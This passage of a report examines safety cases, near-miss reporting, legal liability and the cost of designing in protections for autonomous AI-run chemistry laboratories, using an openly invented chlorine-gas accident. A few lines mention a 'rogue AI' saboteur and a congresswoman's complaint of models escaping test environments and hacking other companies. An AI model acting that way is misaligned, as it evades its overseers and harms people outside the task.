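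These standards would change the layers calculation. IEC 61511 doesn't allow a plant to claim that its ordinary control system reduces risk more than tenfold. If the laboratory's safety kernel were ordinary control software, the calculation would have to assume that it misses one dangerous command in 10 instead of one in 100, and the estimate would rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 harmful events a year. To claim one in 100, the laboratory would have to develop and test the kernel as a safety system.

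An AI reviewer would be very hard to rate, because nobody can specify everything a language model should do. A cautious laboratory would still use one but leave it out of the calculation. With both changes, the estimate becomes 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the areas where they work. Stefanakos and colleagues cite it as a source of principles such as protective stops and interlocks. The standard helps prevent a robot arm from hitting or crushing someone, but an arm that meets it could still pour the wrong chemical.

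UL 4600, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, is probably the best model for the laboratory as a whole. It requires the developer to have a safety case, an independent assessment and a way to learn from problems on the road, but it doesn't set a number of test miles that makes a car safe. A laboratory could adopt that structure and use compliance with the other standards as evidence for the safety of its shutdown systems and robots.

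### Who should check the case

The people who write a safety case usually want the laboratory to open, so somebody else needs to check the case. A university's safety staff know the building and can visit at night, but they have the same employer as the researchers. Engineers from another autonomous laboratory would know the technology, though they might be the researchers' competitors or friends. Certification companies have experience with shutdown systems, but the laboratory pays them and they may know little about its chemistry.

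IEC 61508 requires reviewers to be more independent as the possible harm increases, from a different person to a different department to a different organization. A laboratory could do the same. A colleague from another group could review work that uses food coloring, while unattended work with explosives should have reviewers from outside the organization, including a chemist and a functional-safety engineer. They should choose some of the planted faults and keep them secret until the test.

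Regulators have started to discuss what evidence they would want. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester where six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed this for autonomous inspection robots. People who understand both robots and chemistry are still scarce, but graduates of York's doctoral training center for autonomous robots in laboratory experiments, described in Scientific Computing World, would be well suited to this work.

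### What a near-miss report should contain

Accidents are too rare for a laboratory to learn much from them, and one may kill somebody before the laboratory can learn from it. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes. The University of Hawaii explosion in which a researcher lost an arm followed several near misses. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* reports that people noticed static sparks in ungrounded metal equipment several times the day before. Nobody investigated the cause, and the university did not record or circulate the near misses as lessons.

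An autonomous laboratory can record much of what it needs automatically. A useful report would include:

- what the agent requested, what each check decided and what the machines did, with times
- the sensor readings, including any that were missing or out of date
- the materials and quantities, and whether anyone was in the room
- which protections worked, which failed and which never had to act
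- the worst realistic result if the last working protection had failed
- the versions of the AI model, the software and the limits
- anything a person did to rescue the run

Zhang and colleagues would also give each failed run a main label, such as a mistake by the AI model, a broken device or a block by the safety gate. The label names the first event that prevented the run from finishing normally, so that a successful block isn't counted as a broken device. Their existing log adds new entries without overwriting old ones, but someone with administrator access could still alter it. *Safe-SDL* proposes signing the records cryptographically, which would make later changes detectable.

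The laboratory should publish its total runs and hours as well, because five near misses in 100 runs are much worse than five in 100,000. *Safe-SDL* proposes reporting incidents per hour of operation, by severity, and sharing anonymized data between laboratories. Small laboratories would benefit most from the sharing, since few will have enough near misses of their own to see a pattern.

Near misses can also test the layers calculation. In the example, the AI reviewer should let about one dangerous command a year through to the safety kernel. If that rate is right, there is less than a 1% chance that the kernel will stop five or more in a year. If it does stop five, then either the agent is probably issuing dangerous commands more often than the laboratory assumed or the reviewer is missing more of them, and the staff can find out which before anyone gets hurt.

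A rise in incident reports may just mean that people have become more honest. If managers treat every increase as a failure, staff will stop reporting, so a laboratory should pay more attention to serious near misses and repeated causes than to the total number of reports.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Many engineers have seen safety cases that nobody used. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, largely because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

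University laboratories have the same problem with simpler documents. Before the Hawaii explosion, an inspector audited 118 chemical laboratories, but lead researchers often didn't correct the problems found. The checklist didn't establish whether a laboratory used gas storage tanks like the one that exploded. The account of the accident concludes that the inspection had become "a mere formality".

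A longer safety case wouldn't have helped in either example. Asking the people writing the safety case to look for ways the system could kill someone, and rewarding them for finding one, would probably have helped more. The length of a safety case should also depend on the hazard. Two pages are enough for a robot that mixes food coloring, and a small research group that had to write 200 would copy most of them from somebody else.

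The strongest protection against a safety case becoming mere paperwork is evidence that could contradict it. Planting faults tests whether the laboratory's safeguards catch them. Near misses can also contradict the case, and its writers can't change what happened. Reviewers can also ask what the laboratory changed because of its safety case. If nobody can name a new interlock, a smaller bottle or a cancelled experiment, the case probably had no effect on safety.

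## Who is accountable when an automated experiment causes injury

An accident can injure people even in a laboratory with a good safety case. The injured will want to know who will pay, and a prosecutor may want to know whom to charge. In an autonomous laboratory, nobody can sue the software that made the decision behind the accident, and several organizations may have contributed to that decision.

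No court appears to have decided a case about an injury in an autonomous laboratory. Existing law still settles many of the questions such a case would raise, as a hypothetical accident shows.

### An invented accident

A researcher at an American university asks an agent to find a better way to treat plant fibers. The agent uses a general language model from an AI company and sends its experiments to a commercial cloud laboratory in another state. One night the agent adds acid to a vessel that already contains bleach, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A technician who has come in to restock a machine breathes the gas and spends two weeks in the hospital. The ventilation system blows the rest outside, where it injures a neighbor.

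Investigators find that all six parties played some part:

- **The remote user**, the researcher, approved the campaign with one click. The list of permitted reagents included both chemicals.
- **The principal investigator**, the professor who runs the research group, approved the project without looking at the reagents and let the researcher use the agent without training.
- **The laboratory operator** kept both chemicals on the same machine. Its gas detector worked, but all it did was send an e-mail.
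- **The system integrator**, which connected the agent to the machines, wrote a check for incompatible chemicals. The check didn't recognize the trade name under which the operator had listed the bleach, and it let unknown names through.
- **The instrument maker** supplied a dispenser that delivered exactly the volume requested. The dispenser had a socket for an emergency cut-off signal, but nobody had connected it to the gas detector.
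- **The AI developer** made the model that chose the combination. Its own tests had shown that the model sometimes missed hazards of this kind.

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* gives a similar example, in which errors in AI-written code cause a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials and produce noxious gases or other harmful products. Tobias and Wahab note that a remote laboratory is less likely to have someone watching who understands the experiment and can step in. They would call this a safety issue if nobody intended it and a security incident if a saboteur or a rogue AI caused it. A saboteur would also be liable, but the other parties would still have to explain why the equipment carried out the command.

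### Six kinds of responsibility

A person can be responsible for an accident in one sense and not in another:

| Kind | Who pursues it | What they have to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Anyone | The person knew or should have known of the danger and could have done something about it | Blame, an apology, a resignation |
| Workplace enforcement | A safety agency | The employer broke a safety rule or left a known hazard in place | Fines and orders to fix the problem |
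| Negligence | The injured person | Somebody who owed them reasonable care was careless, and this caused the injury | Compensation |
| Product liability | The injured person | A defective product caused the injury | Compensation, often without proof of carelessness |
| Contract | A party to the contract | The other party broke its promise | Payment from one party to the other |
| Criminal law | A prosecutor | Somebody committed a defined offense, beyond reasonable doubt | A fine, probation or prison |

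The technician and the neighbor have no contract with the university or the AI developer, so their claims depend mainly on negligence and product liability. Unlike the neighbor, the technician also has rights against an employer.

### What the operator owes its employees

The main American rule is OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450), in force since 1990. All employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals must keep employees' exposure below legal limits, train those employees, and write a chemical hygiene plan with procedures and equipment that can protect them. The plan must also list the circumstances in which an operation needs the employer's prior approval.

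The standard still applies when software chooses the experiment. An operator that let the agent start any reaction without deciding which ones needed approval would have trouble defending its plan.

The standard covers only work on a "laboratory scale", with containers that one person can handle easily and safely, and it excludes production. A robotic facility with vessels too heavy for a person, or one that makes chemicals for sale, would have to follow OSHA's other rules. The standard also protects only employees, so it doesn't cover the neighbor.

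The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA would have to show that the hazard existed, that the operator or its industry recognized it, that it could kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a practical remedy. Any chemist would recognize the danger of mixing acid with bleach, and connecting the gas detector to the dispenser's cut-off would have been a practical remedy. If the agent had made a new compound that unexpectedly gave off a toxic gas, OSHA would find it harder to prove that anyone recognized the hazard. It might argue instead that the industry knows the danger of running untested reactions while staff are in the building.

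The fines, none of which go to the technician, are small for a company that can afford a robotic laboratory. In 2025 the federal maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and about ten times that for a willful or repeated one.

Workers' compensation pays for the technician's medical care and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, American employees usually can't sue their employer for negligence. The technician's employer, the operator, had the most control over the building, but the technician would probably have to sue the university, the integrator, the instrument maker or the AI developer for anything more. The neighbor could sue all of them and the operator.

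### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | Its main duty | What a claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote user | The goal, the permitted reagents and the decision to start | Take reasonable care when approving experiments | A careful researcher would have noticed the dangerous pair and rejected it |
| Principal investigator | Who used the agent and how much training they had | Supervise the work properly | Better training or supervision would have prevented the approval |
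| Laboratory operator | The stock, the machines, the ventilation and the alarms | Protect employees and take reasonable care not to harm neighbors | The neighbor must prove careless storage or a careless alarm design. For workers' compensation, the technician need only show that the injury came from work |
| System integrator | The compatibility check and the link between agent and machines | Design the check competently | A competent integrator would have blocked names the check didn't recognize |
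| Instrument maker | The dispenser, its cut-off socket and its manual | Supply a safe design and adequate warnings | The design was defective, or the manual didn't explain when to connect the cut-off |
| AI developer | The model, its tests and its warnings | Probably reasonable care in design and warnings, but the law is unsettled | A safer design or a better warning would have prevented the accident |

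The university would normally pay for the researcher's negligence, since employers are liable for what their employees do at work. The principal investigator would be liable only if personally careless, because being the researcher's boss isn't enough. Nobody can bring such a claim unless the user's identity is on record, so the biosecurity checks that cloud laboratories make on new customers would also help injured people.

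The instrument maker has the best defense, because American courts usually don't hold the maker of a sound component liable for a badly designed system unless the maker helped substantially to design that system. If the instrument maker had helped the integrator plan the installation and advised against connecting the cut-off, its defense would be much weaker.

Defendants would have a weak argument here if they claimed that the agent's choice was too unexpected for them to be blamed for the result. An intervening act usually excuses a defendant only if it was unforeseeable, and researchers have published plenty of evidence, such as the LABSHIELD results, that AI models miss laboratory hazards. A careful operator would expect an agent to choose a dangerous pair of chemicals sooner or later, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would choose these two on this night.

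A claimant also has to show that the defendant should have taken some further precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose connecting the gas detector to the cut-off would cost $2,000 a year, the annual chance of a serious release is one in 1,000, and a release would cause $5 million of harm. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so leaving out the connection is negligent. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $500 and the operator might have a defense.

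Courts rarely have such exact figures, and many decide only what a reasonable person would have done. But the operator's own records could supply some of these figures. A safety case that estimated the risk, or a log with three earlier near misses, would help the neighbor's lawyer prove that the operator knew enough to act. The operator's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody keep such records, but the operator should keep them anyway, because a record that it investigated a near miss and fixed the cause is good evidence that it took care.

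When several parties are at fault, the rules for dividing damages can matter as much as the rules for assigning fault. Suppose a jury awards the neighbor $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the university, but the integrator is bankrupt. In states with joint and several liability, the neighbor can collect the full $1 million from the operator, which must then try to recover the others' shares. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the neighbor gets $700,000.

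### Product law in America and Europe

American product liability law developed around physical goods. A court would readily call the dispenser a product, but it might treat the integrator's custom software as a service and would have little precedent for a language model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, though that ruling came early in the case, before any verdict. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that has not become law, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

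The European Union has a clearer answer. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so if the accident happened in Europe in 2027, the dispenser and the agent might fall under different rules.

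Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive also makes proof easier in ways that would matter in this case:

- If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
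- If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court also presumes a defect.
- If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the effect of anything the product learned after sale and how it works with other products. A maker can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared after the product left its control, but not if its own software updates caused the defect. That defense would therefore give little protection to an AI developer that updates its model every few months.

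Makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may not allow this defense. The defense would fail in the chlorine case because safety manuals already describe the danger, but it would be much stronger for a reaction nobody had run before.

The directive protects people, not companies, and doesn't cover property used only for work. The technician and the neighbor could claim for their injuries, but the operator couldn't use it to recover the cost of a corroded robot. The directive also covers products rather than services. A cloud laboratory mainly sells a service, so the neighbor's claim against the operator would still depend mostly on national negligence law.

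The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal matters for laboratories because the new product rules don't help with negligence claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for an AI liability law after recent incidents with AI agents, and discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

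### Machinery rules and the research exclusions

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of machines whose behavior evolves after sale and to keep such machines from acting outside their defined task and space. A company that joins several machines into one working system can count as the manufacturer of that system. In Europe, the integrator in this case would probably count as the manufacturer, as would an operator that built a robotic line for its own use.

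The regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A test rig that a research group builds for one project may qualify for this exclusion. An ordinary pipetting robot that a cloud laboratory uses for years would not, even if every experiment is research.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A chemistry agent that a university built only for its own experiments could therefore fall entirely outside the Act. A general language model doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it, because its developer made it for many purposes. The Act also excludes research on an AI system and testing of it before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

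These exclusions have a limited effect on injured people, because the AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation and somebody can still be liable under other laws for an injury caused by an exempt agent. But the maker of an exempt system doesn't have to produce the risk assessments and records that the Act requires for high-risk systems, so a claimant may have less evidence.

### The prosecution after Sheri Sangji's death

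Sheri Sangji's death is the best-known American precedent for criminal charges over a university laboratory accident. She died after a laboratory fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, on December 29, 2008. California's workplace safety agency fined the university $31,875. Three years after the fire, Los Angeles prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, with willfully breaking safety rules and causing her death. They alleged the defendants hadn't trained her properly, hadn't made her wear suitable clothing and hadn't corrected unsafe conditions in time.

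In 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges against the university. In return it accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promised safety improvements and funded a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Harran reached an agreement in 2014 under which he paid $10,000 to a burn center and did 800 hours of community service. He did not plead guilty, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

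The case never went to trial, so it set no legal precedent, but it showed that prosecutors were willing to charge a professor personally. California's law made this possible because it covers employees who direct or control a workplace or another worker, as well as employers.

In the invented accident, that wording fits the manager of the cloud laboratory better than the principal investigator at the distant university, because the manager controls the laboratory and its technician. The manager is therefore closer to Harran's position. A prosecutor in California would have to prove that the manager willfully broke a safety rule and that this caused death or a permanent or prolonged impairment. Two weeks in the hospital may not be enough. The neighbor's injury wouldn't count under that law because the neighbor isn't an employee.

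The manager's risk would be much higher if the manager had ignored three earlier e-mails from the gas detector about chlorine. Federal law is narrower still, because its main criminal penalty for workplace accidents applies only when a willful violation kills an employee. The maximum sentence for a first offense is six months.

### Bills that would shift liability to AI developers

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It has no legal force, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

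If that liability didn't depend on carelessness, the technician and the neighbor could claim compensation from the AI developer without proving that a better model was possible. But the developer would have two good arguments. The bill covers frontier models, the most advanced ones, so a small model built for chemistry might not count. And the agent was doing what its user had asked, so its mistake might not be an action "against" anybody.

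The sponsors seem to have had a different kind of incident in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that escape from test environments and hack other companies. A clearer definition of "unintended action" would help laboratories a good deal. The sponsors describe their proposal as a floor, so a state could pass a stricter law that plainly covered physical injuries.

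Other proposals would divide liability differently. Rep. Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue an AI company when its model harms them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The senators' proposal could make the researcher liable as well as the AI developer, but only if a court considered a careless approval to be misuse.

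A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. It exempts universities and the companies that deploy or integrate the developers' models. In the chlorine case, the integrator, the operator and the university would not be strictly liable, but the neighbor could still sue them for negligence. The developer might have to pay for an accident that the operator could have prevented with one cable.

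A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute fits a laboratory better. It treats the AI developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay the full damages, but would then divide them according to how much each contributed to the harm. This protects the injured person, and the final division can still reflect that the AI developer did not control the storage shelves.

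Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could reduce open-source development, and could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last risk is plausible for automated laboratories, because an AI company that has to pay for accidents in other people's laboratories may prefer to run its own.

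A more worrying objection, which Ramakrishnan makes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to find those risks. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough by itself and that governments or neutral experts should check developers' work beforehand. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage a cloud laboratory from publishing its near misses. A rule that required every laboratory to report them would leave laboratories less freedom to withhold them.

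### Whom to blame

The law can decide who pays without settling who deserves blame. *Safe-SDL* tries to settle responsibility in advance by giving each layer of its architecture to a different group:

| Layer | Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scientists and principal investigators | The purpose and ethics of the research |
| Safety kernel | Safety engineers and compliance officers | The limits and the settings that enforce them |
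| Physical execution | System integrators and hardware vendors | Machines that do only what the checks have approved |

This map is a useful start because it stops people from assuming that someone else is in charge of safety. It works best within one organization. In the chlorine case, the check for incompatible chemicals belongs to the safety kernel, so the map makes the safety engineers responsible. But the integrator wrote the check, and the operator's staff typed in the trade name that made it fail. The failure happened in the handoff between these two groups, which the map doesn't assign to anyone.

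The map also leaves out the AI developer. This is understandable because the design relies on other parts to catch the AI model's mistakes, but the company with the best information about the model's weaknesses then has no stated duty to share it. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that laboratories spread across several organizations or countries need contracts to assign responsibility, and that the necessary international liability rules don't exist.

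Tobias and Wahab prefer a simpler rule, in which people who know the experiment review and approve every plan and all the code, and remain accountable for what happens. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* points out that no legal system holds machines liable for damages. If laboratories could attribute injuries to "mere 'AI or machine failure'", victims would find it harder to get compensation and laboratories would have less reason to be careful. Tobias and Wahab are right to want liability to stay with the "human users or creators", but in a cloud laboratory that phrase could mean any of the six parties.

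The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged the idea behind such rules in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't be blamed, so nobody is responsible.

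Matthias's argument doesn't apply well to the chlorine accident. The parties could predict that the agent would make dangerous choices, even though they couldn't predict its exact choice, and they could have prevented the harm with ordinary precautions. Similarly, a person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they couldn't have predicted which child it would bite.

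His argument is stronger if the agent makes a new compound that breaks down into a toxic gas that no chemist expected. Even then, people decided to run an unknown reaction, and they decided how much material to use and whether to let a technician into the room. They deserve blame if they took no precautions against surprises. If they used tiny amounts in a sealed cabinet and somebody was hurt anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The technician would still need money for medical care, but workers' compensation or strict liability can provide it without finding anyone at fault, so the responsibility gap is a smaller problem for compensation than for blame.

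In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite mistake. She argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly absorbs the blame, she argues, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

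A possible example is the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against drivers who stopped paying attention.

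In the chlorine case, the researcher who clicked "approve" is the person most likely to receive this treatment. Tobias and Wahab's rule could make the problem worse if laboratories ask one person to approve hundreds of plans and then point to those approvals after an accident. The mammogram experiment showed that reviewers often accept bad advice from software, so a laboratory can't honestly treat one person's approval as its main safeguard.

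A fairer test is whether the person had the information, time, training and authority to prevent the harm. The researcher would deserve much of the blame if the approval screen had displayed "acid and bleach can release chlorine" and they had clicked anyway. But if it had listed 40 trade names, most of the blame would belong to whoever designed the screen and whoever relied on it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* also calls for clear accountability for people who override a system, which is reasonable because an override is usually a deliberate decision.

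### Logs

After an injury, the parties will disagree about what happened, so they need records that nobody could have altered. Besides the contents of a good near-miss report, the logs should include who approved the campaign and the names the agent and the operator each used for the reagents. They should also include every change to a limit, even those made outside the approval process, such as the one in the Toronto campaign. Signed logs like those in *Safe-SDL* help only if the people with a reason to tamper with them don't hold the signing keys.

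The parties must also keep the logs long enough to cover injury claims. Europe's Machinery Regulation requires some machines with evolving behavior to record safety decisions and keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. But an injured person has three years to bring a product claim from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Claims can generally arise up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A laboratory that deletes its logs after a year could easily destroy evidence that would have cleared it.

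The AI developer may hold records that nobody else has, such as the model's inputs and what it wrote before it chose the acid. Some customers ask AI companies to delete these records quickly to protect trade secrets. The contract could instead require the developer to keep them encrypted and release them only after an injury.

### Contracts

The university, the operator, the integrator and the AI developer should agree in writing on several points before the first run:

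- who approves the reagents, and who may change the limits later
- who updates the list of incompatible chemicals when new stock arrives
- what the AI developer must disclose about hazards the model tends to miss, and how much warning it gives before changing the model
- who can stop a run, and who decides whether to restart it
- who keeps which records, and how quickly they must hand them over after an accident
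- who pays for injuries, up to what amount, and with what insurance

The second point would probably have prevented the chlorine accident. It also covers the boundary between groups that *Safe-SDL*'s map leaves open.

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. Suppose the operator has to pay the neighbor $1 million, but the operator's contract with the university limits the university's liability to the $4,000 the university paid for the experiments. The neighbor can still collect the full $1 million from the operator, but the operator can recover only $4,000 of it from the university. Under the new EU directive, a maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

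Such limits can put the cost on the party with the weakest lawyers instead of the one that could have prevented the accident. A large AI company might require a small cloud laboratory to pay for any claim involving the company's model. Both model bills from the Future of Life Institute would void such contracts for frontier developers. Until such a law passes, a small operator should at least refuse to pay for mistakes it couldn't detect.

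### Insurance

A promise to pay $1 million is worth little if the integrator has only $50,000 in the bank, so the contract should also require insurance. Ordinary policies may not cover this accident. Many American business liability policies exclude pollution, and insurers often treat a release of toxic gas as pollution. Policies for software companies commonly exclude bodily injury. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

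The operator and its suppliers could therefore hold three policies between them, none of which would pay the neighbor. The operator can buy separate pollution cover, but the insurer will want to know which chemicals the laboratory stocks and what stops an AI agent from combining them. A safety case would help answer those questions. Before accepting its first order, the operator should describe an accident like this one to its insurer and ask in writing whether the policy would pay, and get the answer in writing.

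## Whether safety costs less when it is designed in than when it is added later

Evidence from other industries suggests that some protections are cheap to add at any time, although the usual argument for early safety design assumes that all of them are expensive to add later. The cable between the gas detector and the dispenser would have been cheap at any time because the dispenser already had a socket for it. Improving the ventilation later, however, might require builders to close the laboratory for weeks and open the ceiling.

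### Spacecraft and software

Late changes can cost more because other work already depends on the earlier decision. An engineer can enlarge a vessel on a drawing in minutes, but once the vessel is installed, someone has to replace it and may also have to replace the pipes, reprogram the robot's positions and repeat the safety tests.

Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated for NASA how fast the cost rises. They counted the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements as 1 if engineers found it while still writing them:

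| When engineers find the mistake | Relative cost of fixing it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Building | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

These figures are for systems that combine hardware and software, such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. They are partly estimates, because one of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project. The last range is too wide for budgeting.

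In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) doubted that the pattern holds for modern software. They checked nine figures from earlier sources that the NASA team had cited and found that only one rested on data from real projects, while four were fictitious examples. They then analyzed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. A typical mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix if developers caught it in the first requirements review and 24 minutes if they caught it in system testing. Most such differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and the only clear increase was threefold.

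The typical project in that sample lasted two months and had six people, and the data stopped at delivery, so the results don't show what a mistake costs once customers depend on the product. Menzies and colleagues also describe a missile-defense system with a million lines of code, in which late fixes were only slightly more expensive than early ones. Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software economics, attributed this to the developers' early work on the system's overall structure. Late changes may therefore be cheap partly because the early design was good.

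The ratio matters because nobody knows beforehand which protections a laboratory will need. If a protection works equally well whenever it is added, it is worth paying for early when

chance that the laboratory will need it > cost now ÷ cost later

A 5% chance of needing a protection is enough to justify building it in from the start if adding it later costs 21 times as much, the low end of NASA's range for the testing stage. If the cost rises only from 13 to 24, as in the software projects, the chance has to be above 54%. A builder who applied the NASA figures to everything would pay for a lot of software the laboratory never used.

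### Building sites and chemical plants

The construction industry has its own version of the argument, the time-safety influence curve, which Szymberski drew in 1997. In it, the ability to improve safety falls steeply during planning and design and stays low once building starts. Safety specialists cited the curve for years, though little evidence supported it.

Lingard, Saunders and colleagues, in *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, tested the idea on 23 construction projects in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They scored the protections used in 43 pieces of work, such as installing a roof, from 1 for protective equipment to 5 for removing the hazard. Scores were higher where teams had chosen more of the protections before building began (a strong correlation of 0.74). But the Australian projects scored much higher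 on average than the American ones, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between the countries.

*Validation of Time-Safety Influence Curve Using Empirical Safety and Injury Data* (Karakhan, Rajendran and Gambatese, 2018) also linked the timing of safety work to incident rates in 64 American projects. This doesn't prove that early planning prevented accidents, because careful companies may both plan early and have fewer accidents for other reasons. Neither study reports that early protections were cheaper. The construction evidence for early decisions is therefore stronger on safety than on savings.

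Chemical engineers have a similar idea called inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding equipment to contain it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, summed it up in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak." A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, relied on added equipment while storing tens of tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient. In 1984 a tank of it overheated and the gas killed thousands of people. The refrigeration system was off, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralize the gas couldn't handle the amount released. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, there would have been far less to leak.

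Correcting a hazard late can be expensive. In 2008, an explosion killed two workers at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, that stored methyl isocyanate. Bayer announced a $25 million project to cut its stock of the chemical by 80%, then decided in 2011 not to resume making it. Planning for smaller stocks from the start would probably have cost less, but we can't confirm this because the plant wasn't built that way.

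Removing one hazard can also increase another. A plant that stores less may need more deliveries, and a laboratory that uses 30 mL feed bottles needs somebody to change them more often.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Early design has another problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

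*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, which illustrate the dilemma well. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible, and few engineers would have foreseen this case.

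Cruise corrected the fault by updating the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The change was quick, but California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because regulators said it had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The losses from correcting a system after deployment therefore include trust and operating time, and they can be much larger than the engineering bill.

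Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. For a laboratory, that means settling what is hard to change and keeping everything else adjustable.

Builders can also test procedures and safety rules before using them on a full system. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues describe "frugal twins", which are cheap, simplified versions of a large automated system. Researchers can use one to find faults in a procedure before sending it to a central facility. Wattoo and colleagues test safety rules for robot arms in simulation and on a simple testbed. A cheap copy that handles water can reveal a collision or a missing step, but not a reaction that gives off too much heat.

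### What to settle before the first run

No laboratory seems to have published what it paid for a protection at the design stage and what the same protection cost as a retrofit. The table below therefore relies on engineering judgment:

| Feature | What a late change involves | Best approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | New ducts and fans, and a closed laboratory | Size it early for the most hazardous work planned |
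| Layout | Moving machines, reprogramming robots, repeating the hazard analysis | Settle early |
| Independent shut-off | Rewiring, or replacing machines that have no input for it | Settle early |
| Sensors | Finding space and connections; past runs stay unmeasured | Install the essential ones and leave room for more |
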